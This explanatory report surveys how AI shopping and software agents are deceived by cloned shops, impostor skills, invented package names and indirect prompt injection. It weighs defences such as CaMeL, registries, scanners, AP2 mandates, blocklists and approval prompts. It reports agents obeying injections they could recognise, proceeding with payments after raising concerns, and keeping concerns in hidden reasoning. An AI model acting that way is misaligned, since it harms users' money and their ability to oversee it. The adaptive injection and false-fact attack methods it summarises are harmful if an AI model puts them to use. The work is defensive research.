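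In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the resulting false alarms. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate general-purpose model they tried as a filter, wrongly flagged 14.3% of harmless pages when it read the pages' code. If such errors were independent, an agent comparing ten honest shops would get at least one false alarm 79% of the time. A small detector that the researchers trained themselves wrongly flagged only 1.35%, which would lower the 79% to 13%. However, they had trained it on the same kind of pages.

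Other designs prevent untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes. In CaMeL, one model writes a plan based on the user's request before the agent reads any outside content. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the web pages and extracts details such as prices. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that the system also checks each tool call based on where its data came from. A hidden instruction on a shop's page can't make the agent email the user's card number to a stranger, because the plan contains no such step.

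### Results for current models

In OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The security company Gray Swan also tested it with 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, also reports large gains. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, attacks on browser agents running on Opus 5 never succeeded across 129 scenarios, and the attack success rate on Gray Swan's test was 2.0% after 15 attempts. The two companies may have used different sets of attacks.

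*BrowseSafe++* reports less reassuring results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Perplexity, collected injections that a browser agent had encountered on real websites. Unmodified, these injections succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the model. An automated attacker then rewrote each failed injection in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task. This raised the success rate to 31% on Claude Sonnet 5, 65% on GPT-5.5 and between 79% and 95% on five other models.

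Changing an agent's answer was much easier than making it take an action, such as altering the user's files. On Sonnet 5, the rewritten attacks succeeded 41% of the time when they needed only a different answer, but 8% when they needed an action. On GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%. Gray Swan's attacks aimed at harmful actions such as data theft and unauthorised payments. An impostor often needs the agent only to recommend the wrong shop, so low success rates on Gray Swan's test don't show that an agent will resist this.

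Models also followed injections that they could recognise. In 74% of the cases where a model obeyed one, the same model flagged it as an attack when asked separately. The agents in ScamWorld showed a similar gap between judging a page and acting on it.

### Why false facts get through

If the user names a shop, an agent can ignore what other pages say about which shop is best. But an agent asked to find the best shop has to let descriptions, prices and reviews influence its choice, most of which strangers wrote. Training it to disregard all of this material would make it useless for the task.

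CaMeL has the same difficulty. Its plan for buying a handbag might be to search for shops, select the best offer and pay up to £200. If the second model selects a cloned shop, the clone gets paid without altering any of these steps. A rule against paying anyone whose details came from a web page would stop the clone, but it would also stop the agent from buying at any shop it had found for itself.

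OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. It says that catching these attacks with a filter becomes as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) observes that research on prompt injection, including work on defences, has mostly treated the attack as a command for the agent to obey.

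Some experiments support the argument indirectly. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) compared injections that pursue a fixed attacker goal with injections that aim for a wrong result close to what the user wanted. Using the second kind raised the success rate within three attempts on a standard set of agent tasks from 2.3% to 32.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, from 1.5% to 7.5% on Claude Opus 5, and from 1.6% to 21.5% on Meta-SecAlign, a model trained specifically to ignore planted instructions. These attacks were still injections, so they show only that resistance weakens as the attacker's goal gets closer to the user's.

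*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tested false facts more directly, on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5. Both models flagged planted content most often when it tried to change the user's goal, and least often when it misstated the situation or what the agent had observed. Spotlighting, a defence that marks outside text so that the model treats it as data instead of instructions, raised the rate at which GLM-5 acted on false observations from 7.1% to 18.6%, possibly because models tend to rely on data. Another defence, repeating the user's request after the outside text, reduced the overall rate at which the models followed planted content from 12.9% to 9.3% on GLM-5 and from 12.0% to 5.4% on Sonnet.

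Persuasion and altered details can also change what an agent buys, without a command. In one example from *AgentLAB* (2026), an agent that could have bought a shirt for about $14 paid $49.99 after reading, among other claims, that premium shirts last three times longer. When Shi and colleagues changed prices during checkout, GPT-5.1 failed the safety test in 89% of cases and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in 90%, even with instructions meant to prevent this.

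Telling an agent to question its sources helps. Chen, Ren and colleagues gave three of the more vulnerable models a prompt that covered misinformation as well as injection and told them to compare sources. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 25% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20% to 13% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17% to 6% on MiniMax M2.7. The researchers argue that agents also need to check where claims come from and whether apparently separate sources are independent.

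### Limiting the damage

The main reply to the argument is that an agent can be deceived without doing much harm. OpenAI reasons that an attacker needs both a way to influence the agent and an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, so developers can guard the action even if they can't detect the deception. Its Safe Url system checks whether ChatGPT is about to send a third party information from the conversation. If so, it either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

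A check like this could have protected the user in F-Secure's test, because a shop doesn't need a social security number to sell a coat. It would help less against a cloned shop, since every online purchase involves sending an address and payment details to a third party. Restricting payees would work better if the user had named the retailer and the system knew which account belonged to it. If the agent can choose any shop, someone other than the agent has to decide which sellers it may pay.

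Some evidence suggests that limits on agents' actions help. OpenAI tested agents in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files. A policy on when to ask the user before acting cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%, and GPT-6 Astra's from 6.8% to 4.3%. These tests didn't involve cloned shops.

A control that checks only whether the user authorised a payment can miss a bad choice. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses cryptographic signatures to protect the record of what an agent may buy. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), researchers planted instructions in a product description to make the shopping agent rank that product first. The attack did not need access to the signatures or the payment system, because it changed the agent's choice before the protocol recorded it.

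## What can registries, shops and payment systems do?

A language model has to judge a shop or tool largely by its text, while a registry or bank can demand proof that is hard to fake. That proof can show who controls a name, but it rarely shows that the holder is the supplier the user meant.

### What proof of identity establishes

Most online proof of identity shows that somebody controls a domain, an account or a signing key. A publisher signs a file with the private half of a signing key, and anyone with the public half can check who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since.

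Website certificates, which let a browser open an encrypted connection, rely on such keys. An applicant for a basic certificate only has to show that they control the web address, for example by placing a particular file on the site. This takes minutes and is often free. One clone of the Russell & Bromley shop used the address "russellandbromleylondon". Whoever registered that address controlled it, and so could get a valid certificate for it. A customer's card number would then be encrypted on its way to the site, but the criminal running the site could still read it.

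Some certificates also name a company, after the issuer has checked that the company exists. But different companies can have the same name. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll set up a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and got a certificate in that name, although the well-known payments company Stripe is a Delaware corporation. Everything in the certificate was true, so catching this kind of impostor requires a separate record of which domain or company the user has in mind.

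### Names tied to an owner

The official MCP Registry, a public directory of MCP servers that is still in preview, ties each server's name to its publisher's GitHub account or domain. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account "alice" can publish only under names that begin "io.github.alice/". The owner of example.com can use names that begin "com.example". To prove control of a domain, the publisher puts a public key in the domain's DNS records, or in a file on the website, and signs in with the matching private key. Only an organisation's owners can publish under its GitHub name, because otherwise any member could overwrite its servers.

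ClawHub has a similar rule for plugins. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, only the "@openclaw" account can publish a plugin whose name starts with "@openclaw". ClawHub was not enforcing the rule consistently when researchers found the squatted prefixes in June 2026.

Such rules stop an attacker from publishing under somebody else's name, but not under a similar one. The attacker who copied the Paperclip skills owned the GitHub account "getpaperclipai" and could have proved it to any registry. An attacker who registers an account that models wrongly name as a project's owner could also prove ownership of that account.

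A verified name also doesn't guarantee what is behind it. The MCP Registry checks that a publisher controls the server's name, but not that it controls the web address to which the listing sends agents, so a server called "com.example/weather" may run on an unrelated domain. For container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, the registry checks that the image carries the server's name. But Mondoo's *CVE-2026-45781* describes a flaw in which versions before 1.7.9 skipped this check and accepted the listing if the site hosting the image was refusing requests because it had received too many.

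An agent that connects to a server directly gets even less assurance. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) points out that the protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so trust depends on the server's address or its location on the user's computer.

### Reserved and similar names

Registries can keep well-known names for their owners. NuGet, the registry for Microsoft's .NET software, lets an organisation reserve a prefix for package names, and its packages with that prefix then carry a badge. According to *Child Thread*, a survey of such schemes by Rust developers, other publishers' packages that already use the prefix can stay, but without the badge.

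ClawHub's staff decide disputed names case by case. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* lists the public evidence a brand can offer, such as control of its domain, its GitHub history or a trademark. Staff may transfer the name, hide the listing or refuse the claim. ClawHub also rejects "official", "verified", "trusted" and 13 other words as topic labels on skills. This prevents the simplest false claims of approval in labels, but a publisher can still make such claims in the description.

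Reservation works for exact names that somebody thought to protect. It does little for small suppliers nobody has heard of, and a brand can't reserve every name a model might invent for it. A registry could reserve the invented names that recur most often, as ClawHub was considering, but it would have to test for them again whenever a new model came out.

Similarity checks compare a new name with existing ones and block or flag close matches. PyPI, for example, ignores differences in capital letters and between hyphens and underscores. UpGuard, a security company, warns that without such a rule an attacker could register "hubspot" alongside the genuine "HubSpot". These checks catch misspellings well but are much weaker against names that add words to a genuine one and names that models invent. Widening the checks to block less similar names would also block many honest developers.

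### Signed releases

A signature on each release stops an attacker from altering a file on its way to the user. It can also stop an attacker who has stolen the publisher's password but not the signing key, provided the user's software accepts only releases with a valid signature from the usual key. Signing is therefore one of the few measures that help when an attacker takes over a genuine tool.

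Registries can also tie a release to its source code. Since December 2025, Docker (2025) has linked each MCP server it builds for its catalogue to one exact version of the code. ClawHub offers trusted publishing for plugins, which lets it accept releases from a particular GitHub project and automated workflow. The developer then doesn't have to store a long-lived password there, where it could be stolen. The developer has to publish a first release the ordinary way before setting this up.

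Signing does not protect against an impostor who signs with their own key. The signature on a fake "improved" skill would prove only that the same person published every version. Attackers can also misuse somebody else's signed software, as the TrojanPony campaign did.

### Review before and after publication

ClawHub now hides every new release from search and blocks its installation until automated security checks finish. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or time out, the release stays unpublished. Updates go through the same process. This should stop malware that the scanners can already detect.

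OpenClaw's *Security Audits* says the main test is whether a skill's name, description, permissions and contents fit together. A weather skill that requests bank passwords would fail. But an impostor that requests only what the genuine skill needs may pass. For example, a fake email tool can request access to the user's mailbox without seeming suspicious, because a real one needs it too. OpenClaw warns that a "Pass" doesn't guarantee safety.

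Reviewers also can't inspect what a skill will fetch in the future. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test skill that passed review and that its makers could change afterwards. To guard against this, a registry would have to keep checking the outside pages a skill depends on, or forbid skills from taking instructions from them.

The official MCP Registry does far less checking. In the MCP Registry policy, its operators tell users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and explain that they rely on package registries such as npm, and on other directories that draw on the official list, for closer checks. They intend agents' software to use those other directories rather than the official one.

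Registries with stricter selection list far fewer servers. UpGuard counts about 57 in GitHub's MCP registry, which accepts only official servers, and more than 3,500 in the open registry Smithery, where 92% are unverified. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares known attacks on MCP with the available defences and finds that most defences concentrate on tools, while registries and the supply chain are among the less protected parts.

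### Why do scanners disagree?

Different scanners often flag different skills. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, studied 67,453 skills that were on ClawHub on May 31, 2026. Each had gone through three scanners:

- VirusTotal runs files past about 70 antivirus engines and checks the reputation of web addresses.
- Static analysis looks for risky patterns in code and text, such as commands that delete files.
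- SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a language model among other methods to judge whether a skill's instructions and permissions are risky.

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 of the skills, or 52.8%. Of these, 81.9% had a warning from only one scanner. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the total. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either of them flagged.

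The scanners disagree somewhat less than these figures suggest. SkillSpector flagged almost half of all skills, and it alone flagged 26,527 of them, or 91% of the skills flagged by only one scanner. Because the other two each flagged less than 8%, neither could have had more than a 16% overlap with it, but SkillSpector did flag 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged. The disagreement between VirusTotal and static analysis is more striking because they flagged similar numbers of skills but had only 586 in common, about 6% of their combined total.

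ClawHub's own system, ClawScan, bases its verdict on the scanners' results and other information, such as where the skill came from. The table shows the percentage of skills in each group that each scanner had flagged.

| ClawScan's verdict | Number of skills | VirusTotal | Static analysis | SkillSpector | No scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 32.7 | 63.4 |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7 | 12.0 | 75.3 | 20.9 |
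| Malicious | 206 | 72.8 | 12.6 | 6.8 | 24.3 |

VirusTotal flagged most of the malicious skills, and SkillSpector flagged most of the suspicious ones. Koc and colleagues attribute this difference to what each scanner examines. VirusTotal's antivirus engines detect harmful files, while SkillSpector detects broad permissions and poorly disclosed behaviour, which are also common in legitimate skills.

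Blocking every skill that any of the three scanners flags would work badly. With that rule, ClawHub would have rejected 15,273 of the skills it rated clean, more than a third, and still let through 50 of the 206 it rated malicious. Blocking only skills that all three flag would have caught very little.

The verdicts don't reliably show which scanner was right. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, produced them after seeing the scanners' results, and the study doesn't include human judgements. Its researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, so they were studying their own organisations' products. ClawHub has since changed its methods, and its November 2026 description lists SkillSpector, ClawScan and a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent, but not VirusTotal.

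### Removal

When prevention fails, a registry can still limit the number of victims by acting quickly. PyPI did this with the Paperclip attacker's packages, but skills.sh did not act quickly on the skills.

ClawHub lets users report impersonation and can hide a listing while its staff investigate. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*, ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, sends automatic warnings in the worst cases, and may ban publishers who don't improve by a deadline. The official MCP Registry removes malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but keeps servers that do the same thing as others. A working lookalike that hides its harmful behavior could therefore stay listed until somebody proved it was malware.

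Removing a tool from a registry doesn't remove copies elsewhere. The MCP Registry marks a removed server as deleted but normally leaves its details available to other directories, which have to remove their own listings. Removal alone also doesn't delete the tool from users' computers or recover a stolen password.

### One purchase, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) are open standards for purchases by agents. UCP covers the agent's interactions with the shop, such as filling a basket and checking out, and AP2 adds signed proof of what the user agreed to.

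Suppose a user wants a black handbag for up to £200 and stays to approve the purchase. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* and UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* describe roughly these steps:

1. The agent finds a shop and fills a basket. AP2 doesn't govern how the agent chooses the shop.
2. The agent's platform and the shop read each other's profiles. The shop's profile is a file on its own domain that includes its public keys.
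3. The shop sends the final items and prices with its signature. The platform must check this signature against the key in the shop's profile before showing the order to the user.
4. A trusted surface, meaning an ordinary program without a language model, displays the order. The user approves it, perhaps with a fingerprint.
5. The trusted surface signs two records, called mandates. The Checkout Mandate covers what the user is buying, and the Payment Mandate covers the payee, the amount and the means of payment.
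6. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet. The provider checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
7. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the user approved the order it signed, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to that order.
8. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

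AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, because its designers assume that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The agent can carry the mandates but can't alter them without invalidating a signature.

### Is the shop verified to the agent?

The shop and the payment companies receive strong proof that the user, or a platform they trust, approved the order. The agent's platform receives proof only that the order came from whoever controls the key in the shop's profile. Since the shop publishes that key itself, the signature proves little more about the shop's identity than a website certificate does.

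A cloned shop could therefore pass every check in the list. It could publish its own key on its own domain and sign a price for a bag that it will never send. No step compares its domain with that of the retailer the user meant. The user might notice the switch when approving the order, but a familiar brand name on the screen wouldn't help them spot it.

AP2 offers better protection when the user sets limits in advance. In its autonomous mode, the user signs an open mandate with conditions, and the agent completes the purchase later, when the user is away. The conditions can include a maximum amount, an expiry time, particular products, and lists of allowed merchants and payees.

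Different parties enforce the lists of allowed merchants and allowed payees. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* makes the merchant responsible for checking the Checkout Mandate, including whether the merchant is on the allowed list. A criminal running a cloned shop would ignore the result. The credential provider, and the card network if one is involved, check the list of allowed payees before releasing a payment token, so their check can stop a payment to the clone.

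Both lists are optional, and the agent drafts them for the user to approve. If the agent has already mistaken the clone for the retailer, it may put the clone on the list. Each entry must have a name and an identifier, but the website is optional, so the user may see nothing that distinguishes the clone from the retailer. The list is most useful when it comes from a source the agent can't change, such as the user's past purchases or a bank's directory of retailers.

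According to AP2's own security notes, a manipulated agent may choose a malicious product, but the merchant's signature guarantees the integrity of the offer and the user's limits cap the damage. A user who authorises a single purchase of up to £200 could lose that amount, while one who authorises £200 a month for a year, with no overall budget, could lose £2,400.

The approval screen also matters. Unit 42 describes a hypothetical attack in which a hostile web page makes the agent add a gift card for the attacker to the user's order. If the screen shows only the total, the user may approve the altered order, and the signatures will then confirm it. Unit 42 concludes that agent commerce needs more safeguards than AP2 provides.

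### Other payment schemes

OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol dates from September 2025. According to Agentic Payment Research's *Protocol Deep Dive*, it connects an AI assistant directly to a shop's checkout and to Stripe's payment system. The assistant passes on a token that Stripe has limited to one seller and a maximum amount.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an approved agent sign its requests, so shops can tell it from other bots. Mastercard developed Verifiable Intent with Google to record what a user authorised. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog, an unofficial site, reports that Google and Mastercard handed AP2 and Verifiable Intent to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, in May 2026. Like AP2, the Visa and Mastercard schemes mainly help shops and banks trust the agent, rather than help the agent trust them.

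Still, these systems make cloned shops less profitable. A clone that receives a token limited to one purchase can't sell the user's card number or charge the card again. To collect money, it also needs an account with a bank or payment processor, which has to check the business behind the account. Criminals can pass this check with stolen identities or shell companies, but it comes closer to verifying the merchant than anything in the mandates.

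A clone can avoid all of this by supporting no protocol and waiting for the many agents that fill in ordinary web forms. Payment companies can protect those agents' users by giving the agent a virtual card number that works for only one purchase or one seller.

### Who bears the loss?

A user whose agent paid a cloned shop might argue that they never authorised the payment or that the goods never arrived. The second argument is usually stronger, because the user did tell the agent to buy something.

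Visa's and Mastercard's rules let the user's bank reverse a card payment for goods that didn't arrive (a chargeback), generally within 120 days. The money comes from the clone's bank or payment processor, which then has to recover it from the criminal. If the criminal has emptied the account, the bank or processor bears the loss, which gives it a reason to vet new shops and delay their payouts.

In the United States, federal law limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. A payment counts as authorised if the person who made it had the holder's actual, implied or apparent authority. The law is unsettled on how this applies to a software agent that picked the wrong shop. The user can avoid the question by reporting the undelivered bag as a billing error, in writing, within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. Federal rules for debit cards don't treat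 undelivered goods as an error, so debit card users depend mainly on chargebacks.

In the United Kingdom, Section 75 of the Consumer Credit Act makes a credit card company jointly liable for a seller's misrepresentation or breach of contract on items that cost more than £100 and up to £30,000. It generally requires a direct link between the card company, the buyer and the seller, so the user might lose this protection if an AI company charged their card and then paid the shop from its own account.

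Since October 2024, UK banks have also had to refund most victims who are tricked into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The rules assume that the criminal deceived a person, so a bank might dispute a claim if the criminal deceived only the agent.

In the European Union, banks must refund unauthorised payments, and the customer usually pays at most €50. The Payment Services Directive gives customers no general right to a refund for payments they authorised to a fraudster, so a user whose agent paid a clone by card would again rely mostly on a chargeback. If the clone instead stole the card details and criminals used them later, those charges would normally count as unauthorised in all three places.

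AP2's signed records can help or hurt the user in a dispute. A signed mandate makes it harder for the user to deny approving the order, but the shop's signature proves what it promised to deliver. AP2 provides this evidence but leaves others to decide the dispute. PayPal says accountability under AP2 rests with parties such as the user, the merchant or the card issuer, "and not the agent". That would give the agent's developer little financial reason to prevent bad choices, unless a court or a contract makes the developer liable.

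These protections depend on how the agent pays. AP2 can also work with digital currencies, which have no chargebacks. When an agent installs a malicious package that steals passwords or access keys, there may be no payment to reverse.

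## What can the agent and its user do before acting?

Refunds come after the loss and don't undo the theft of a password, so users are better off if the agent rejects an impostor before paying, logging in or installing anything. The agent may also have evidence of which supplier its user has in mind, which registries usually lack.

### Evidence of what the user meant

*SkillFence* (2022) used such evidence against voice squatting. Suppose an Alexa user says "open Fitbit" and a squatter has registered a skill called "Phitbit". The names sound the same, so better speech recognition wouldn't help. But someone who wants the Fitbit skill has probably visited Fitbit's website or installed its phone app. SkillFence is a browser extension that looks for those traces in the user's browsing history and list of Android apps.

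The extension then has to work out which skill belongs to Fitbit. It can't rely on a skill's listing in Amazon's store, because a squatter can put Fitbit's addresses in it. The researchers got a "Phitbit" skill through Amazon's review with Fitbit's real privacy policy and login addresses in the listing, though they never published it. In one round, Amazon's reviewers asked for Phitbit, got the genuine Fitbit skill and told the researchers that theirs didn't work. SkillFence therefore trusts a skill only if the company's own website links to that skill's page on Amazon, since a squatter can't add links to the company's website.

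SkillFence enables the matching skill and disables those with similar names. In a test of 106 computer-spoken requests for skills that had a similar-sounding rival, Alexa opened the wrong skill 30 times by default and never after these changes.

For the main test, the researchers recruited 116 people who owned an Alexa device and an Android phone. They collected each person's apps, relevant browsing history and the skills they used, then set up a test account for each person. SkillFence wrongly disabled 9.17% of the skills that people needed, leaving the 90.83% that the paper describes as secured. It also failed to disable 19.83% of potential squatters, which is the study's false acceptance rate. The researchers counted a skill as a potential squatter if a person didn't use it but its name sounded close to one they did use, so these weren't known attackers.

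In spoken requests for the skills these people used, SkillFence cut the times the wrong skill opened from 23 to 6 and raised the times the right one opened from 194 to 251. In all six remaining errors, either the company's website had no link to the skill or the person's history showed no sign of the company.

The missing links are a bigger problem than these results suggest. At least 72 of the 162 skills that people used had no link, and the researchers verified skills and added them by hand. Among 3,659 skills that connect to a user's account with another company, an automated search found links for only 474, or 13%. Setup also took about an hour, because Amazon's site let the extension change only one skill at a time. The researchers didn't study people's experience with SkillFence in daily use.

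A shopping agent could apply the same idea with better evidence, such as order confirmations, saved logins and card statements. If the user has bought from a retailer before, the agent can take the retailer's web address from an old receipt and reject any other site that uses the same name. For software, it can check whether a project's website links to the package, GitHub account or MCP server it is about to use. This would probably have exposed the "getpaperclipai" copy, because the genuine project's developers had no reason to link to it.

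Attackers can plant false evidence, so SkillFence counted a website only if the user had visited it in several sessions and opened at least three pages each time. An agent that reads email needs a similar rule, because a phishing message can be made to look like an old receipt. The user's history also doesn't help with a shop the user has never visited. CredLeakBench showed that agents don't always use the right address even when they have it, so developers should build the address comparison into the agent's software instead of leaving it to the model.

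### Checks before installing a package

The simplest check is whether the package exists in the registry. Installing a nonexistent package would fail anyway, so the check matters mostly when an agent writes the name into code that somebody will run later. Once an attacker registers the name, the check passes even though installing the package is now dangerous.

This affects many of the names that models get wrong. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, tested small open models on 300 programming requests, about a third of them designed to provoke invented names. Their detector raised 179 warnings, and in half of these the package already existed on PyPI. Attackers had not necessarily registered all of these packages. The name "pil", probably a confusion with the name that programs use for the real package Pillow, accounts for 36 of the warnings. The researchers didn't check every registered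 name to see whether it was harmful.

Raj and Sahu trained a classifier to judge packages that exist, using ten features of a package's name and registry entry. It scored about 0.98 on F1, a measure that combines the share of bad names a detector finds with the share of its warnings that are right (1 is perfect). But each test set contained only 2 to 12 invented names. A rule that flags a package only if it has neither a listed maintainer nor a link to GitHub did just as well. An attacker could get past that rule by adding a link, but the researchers did not test this.

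Hillah and colleagues combined the existence check with a package's age, number of releases, author and description. They tested the detector on 1,734 code samples, 244 of which used an invented package name. The existence check alone found 88.1% of these, and 95.6% of its warnings were correct. Adding the other evidence lowered the share of correct warnings to 91.5% without catching any more invented names.

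We can learn little about attackers from these error rates, because the study counted a name as invented only if the registry had no such package. A plain lookup would have scored 100% by that definition, and any warning about an existing package counted as a mistake. All ten extra warnings were about two recently registered packages with no named author. The researchers don't accuse either of being malicious, and their system gives such packages a probability of about 30%, low enough to suggest a review instead of a block.

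*AgentGuard* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports more useful error rates for a detector tested on registered packages. The detector finds the well-known package that a suspect resembles, compares the two packages' names, files, code and dependencies, and looks at the suspect's history. On 2,337 difficult cases that security analysts had reviewed, it caught 64% of the impostors and wrongly flagged 14% of the genuine packages. This result is a better guide to new attacks than the one from a set made up mostly of publicly documented attacks, where the detector caught 92% and wrongly flagged 5%.

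A package's age is one of the stronger signals because an attacker can copy a description in seconds but can't easily backdate a package. Comparing code is less reliable because it assumes an impostor will differ noticeably from the original. The TrojanPony attacker added malware to the popular skills but kept them working, and a package built the same way might pass this check.

All these methods put honest newcomers at a disadvantage. Raj and Sahu expect their classifier to flag genuine new packages for months after publication, because such packages have little history and few links.

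Age can also be a rule on its own, since several installation tools can now refuse any release less than a set number of days old. The delay gives others time to discover an attack. *package managers need to cool down* (2026) cites William Woodruff's analysis of ten supply-chain attacks, eight of which gave attackers a window of opportunity of less than a week. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to the packages a project uses, has offered such a delay since July 2025. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) found in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that 135 of 1,462 popular projects had tried it by the end of April 2026, usually with a wait of seven days.

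A seven-day wait also delays useful updates, including security fixes unless the tool makes an exception for them. It doesn't help if nobody finds the attack within that time. The Paperclip copies stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. One of the two packages that Hillah and colleagues' system flagged was already five months old, so a seven-day rule would not have blocked it.

A check at installation also can't cover code that the agent fetches later. Li, Wu and colleagues describe a demonstration in which a skill's script names a package without specifying a version. The package is harmless or doesn't exist when a reviewer reads the script. The attacker then publishes a malicious version, which the script downloads the next time it runs. Naming an exact version prevents this and takes the author almost no effort, but someone then has to update the version by hand when a real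 fix comes out.

### A separate fraud check before payment

The models in ScamWorld recognised 97% of scam sites when asked directly, including most of those they had paid. A developer could therefore have a second model, or the same one in a fresh session, judge the shop before the agent pays. A separate program should hold the payment details until the shop passes, because the agent may ignore a result that is only advice. In ScamWorld, agents that had raised a concern about a payment still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 attempts (23%).

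How useful such a check is depends heavily on how many shops are fake. Suppose that an agent considers 1,000 shops, of which 10 are fake, and that the check flags 97% of fakes and 5% of honest shops. The 97% comes from ScamWorld and the 5% lies within its range of 0% to 9%, but the number of fakes is invented. The check then flags about 10 fakes (9.7) and 50 honest shops (49.5). In general, the share of warnings that are right is

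P(fake | flagged) = d·f / [d·f + a·(1 − f)]

where f is the share of shops that are fake, d is the detection rate and a is the false alarm rate. Here it is 9.7 / 59.2, or 16%. The table shows what happens when fakes are more or less common.

| Fake shops per 1,000 | Fakes flagged | Honest shops flagged | Share of warnings that are right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97 | 45 | 68 |
| 10 | 9.7 | 49.5 | 16 |
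| 1 | 0.97 | 50 | 2 |

When fakes are rarer, the check catches fewer of them but flags about as many honest shops. In Netcraft's test of questions about large banks and retailers, 0.28% of the links were malicious. At that rate, about 5% of the check's warnings would be correct.

Catching more fakes would hardly raise the share of warnings that are correct. With 10 fakes per 1,000, catching every one would raise it from 16% to 17%, while cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise it to about 50%. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna raised no false alarms in ScamWorld, but the test had only 53 legitimate sites. A model that wrongly flags 5% of legitimate sites would still flag none of the 53 about 7% of the time.

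A check can be worth using even if most of its warnings are wrong. If each fake would have cost the user $200, the check in the middle row saves $1,940 and causes about 50 needless interruptions, a saving of $39 per needless interruption. In the bottom row, the saving is about $4 per needless interruption. That may be acceptable if the agent just asks the user to take a look, but it is too little if the agent drops the shop and an honest seller loses a $200 sale.

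The losses to sellers may also be uneven. If a model tends to misjudge the same sites each time, the 5% means that about 50 shops lose nearly all the customers whose agents use that model, rather than every shop losing a twentieth of them. New and very small shops would probably suffer most, because they have few reviews and little history.

Wu, Liu and colleagues suggest that before the final step of a transaction, agents check the terms that matter to the buyer, such as who receives the money and whether a deposit counts towards the price. But in 817 of the 1,700 cases where agents stopped and warned the user, they did so before the decisive evidence had appeared on the screen. They may have been reacting to the site's general appearance, which a scammer can improve.

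### Browser blocklists

Browsers already check addresses against lists of known dangerous sites. The most widely used is Google Safe Browsing, which Chrome, Safari and Firefox all use. In *7 Days Later*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) followed 286,237 phishing addresses for five months, visiting each about every half hour until it went offline. Safe Browsing listed 18.4% of them.

Speed was as much of a problem as coverage. Half of the phishing sites lasted less than 5.5 hours. Google took a median of 5.8 hours to list a site, and a few very slow cases raised the average to 4.5 days. About 84% of the listings came after the site was gone. Together, these figures imply that Google listed only about 3% of the sites while they were still working.

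The study compared addresses with a list that Google lets others download. Google's real-time checks may catch more. According to KnowBe4's *The Average Malicious Website Exists for Less Than 10 Minutes*, Google expected them to block 25% more phishing attempts. The study also covered only phishing pages. Fake shops may stay up longer, because customers don't complain until their orders fail to arrive, which would give a blocklist more time to catch them.

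A blocklist inconveniences users very little, since it interrupts them only at listed sites. But an honest shop listed by mistake can lose most of its visitors until it gets the listing removed. Consulting a blocklist makes sense for agents, but they shouldn't treat an unlisted address as safe.

### When does asking the user help?

Asking the user helps only if the user can see something the impostor doesn't control. SkillFence considered having Alexa offer a choice between similar skills, but concluded that users couldn't tell which was genuine because skills had no secure identity. Descriptions don't help either, because people in the tool-spoofing study rated the fakes about as trustworthy as the originals.

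Suppose an agent on a cloned site asks its user, "Shall I pay £120 for the black handbag from Russell & Bromley's official shop?" The only evidence that the shop is official is the clone's own page, so the user is approving the impostor's claim about itself. A better request would give the full web address, its registration date, whether the user has bought there before and the name on the account that will receive the money. The agent's software should get these facts from the domain's registration record, the user's order history and the payment company.

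The user also needs the terms, including the total, any extra or recurring charge and whether the shop offers refunds. These have to come from the shop, but a separate program can copy them from the checkout page so that the agent doesn't leave anything out. In ScamWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash rarely wrote a message before the final action, and agents often mentioned concerns only in their internal reasoning. The request for approval should include any concern the agent has recorded.

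Frequent approval requests take away much of the convenience of having an agent. They may also become less effective as users stop reading them. If 1% of shops are fake, a user who has to approve every purchase sees about 99 requests involving real shops for each one involving a fake. An agent could ask only when it is about to pay a seller for the first time, when the terms have changed or when a check has raised a warning. If 30 of a user's 100 purchases a year are from new sellers, asking only about those cuts requests by 70%.

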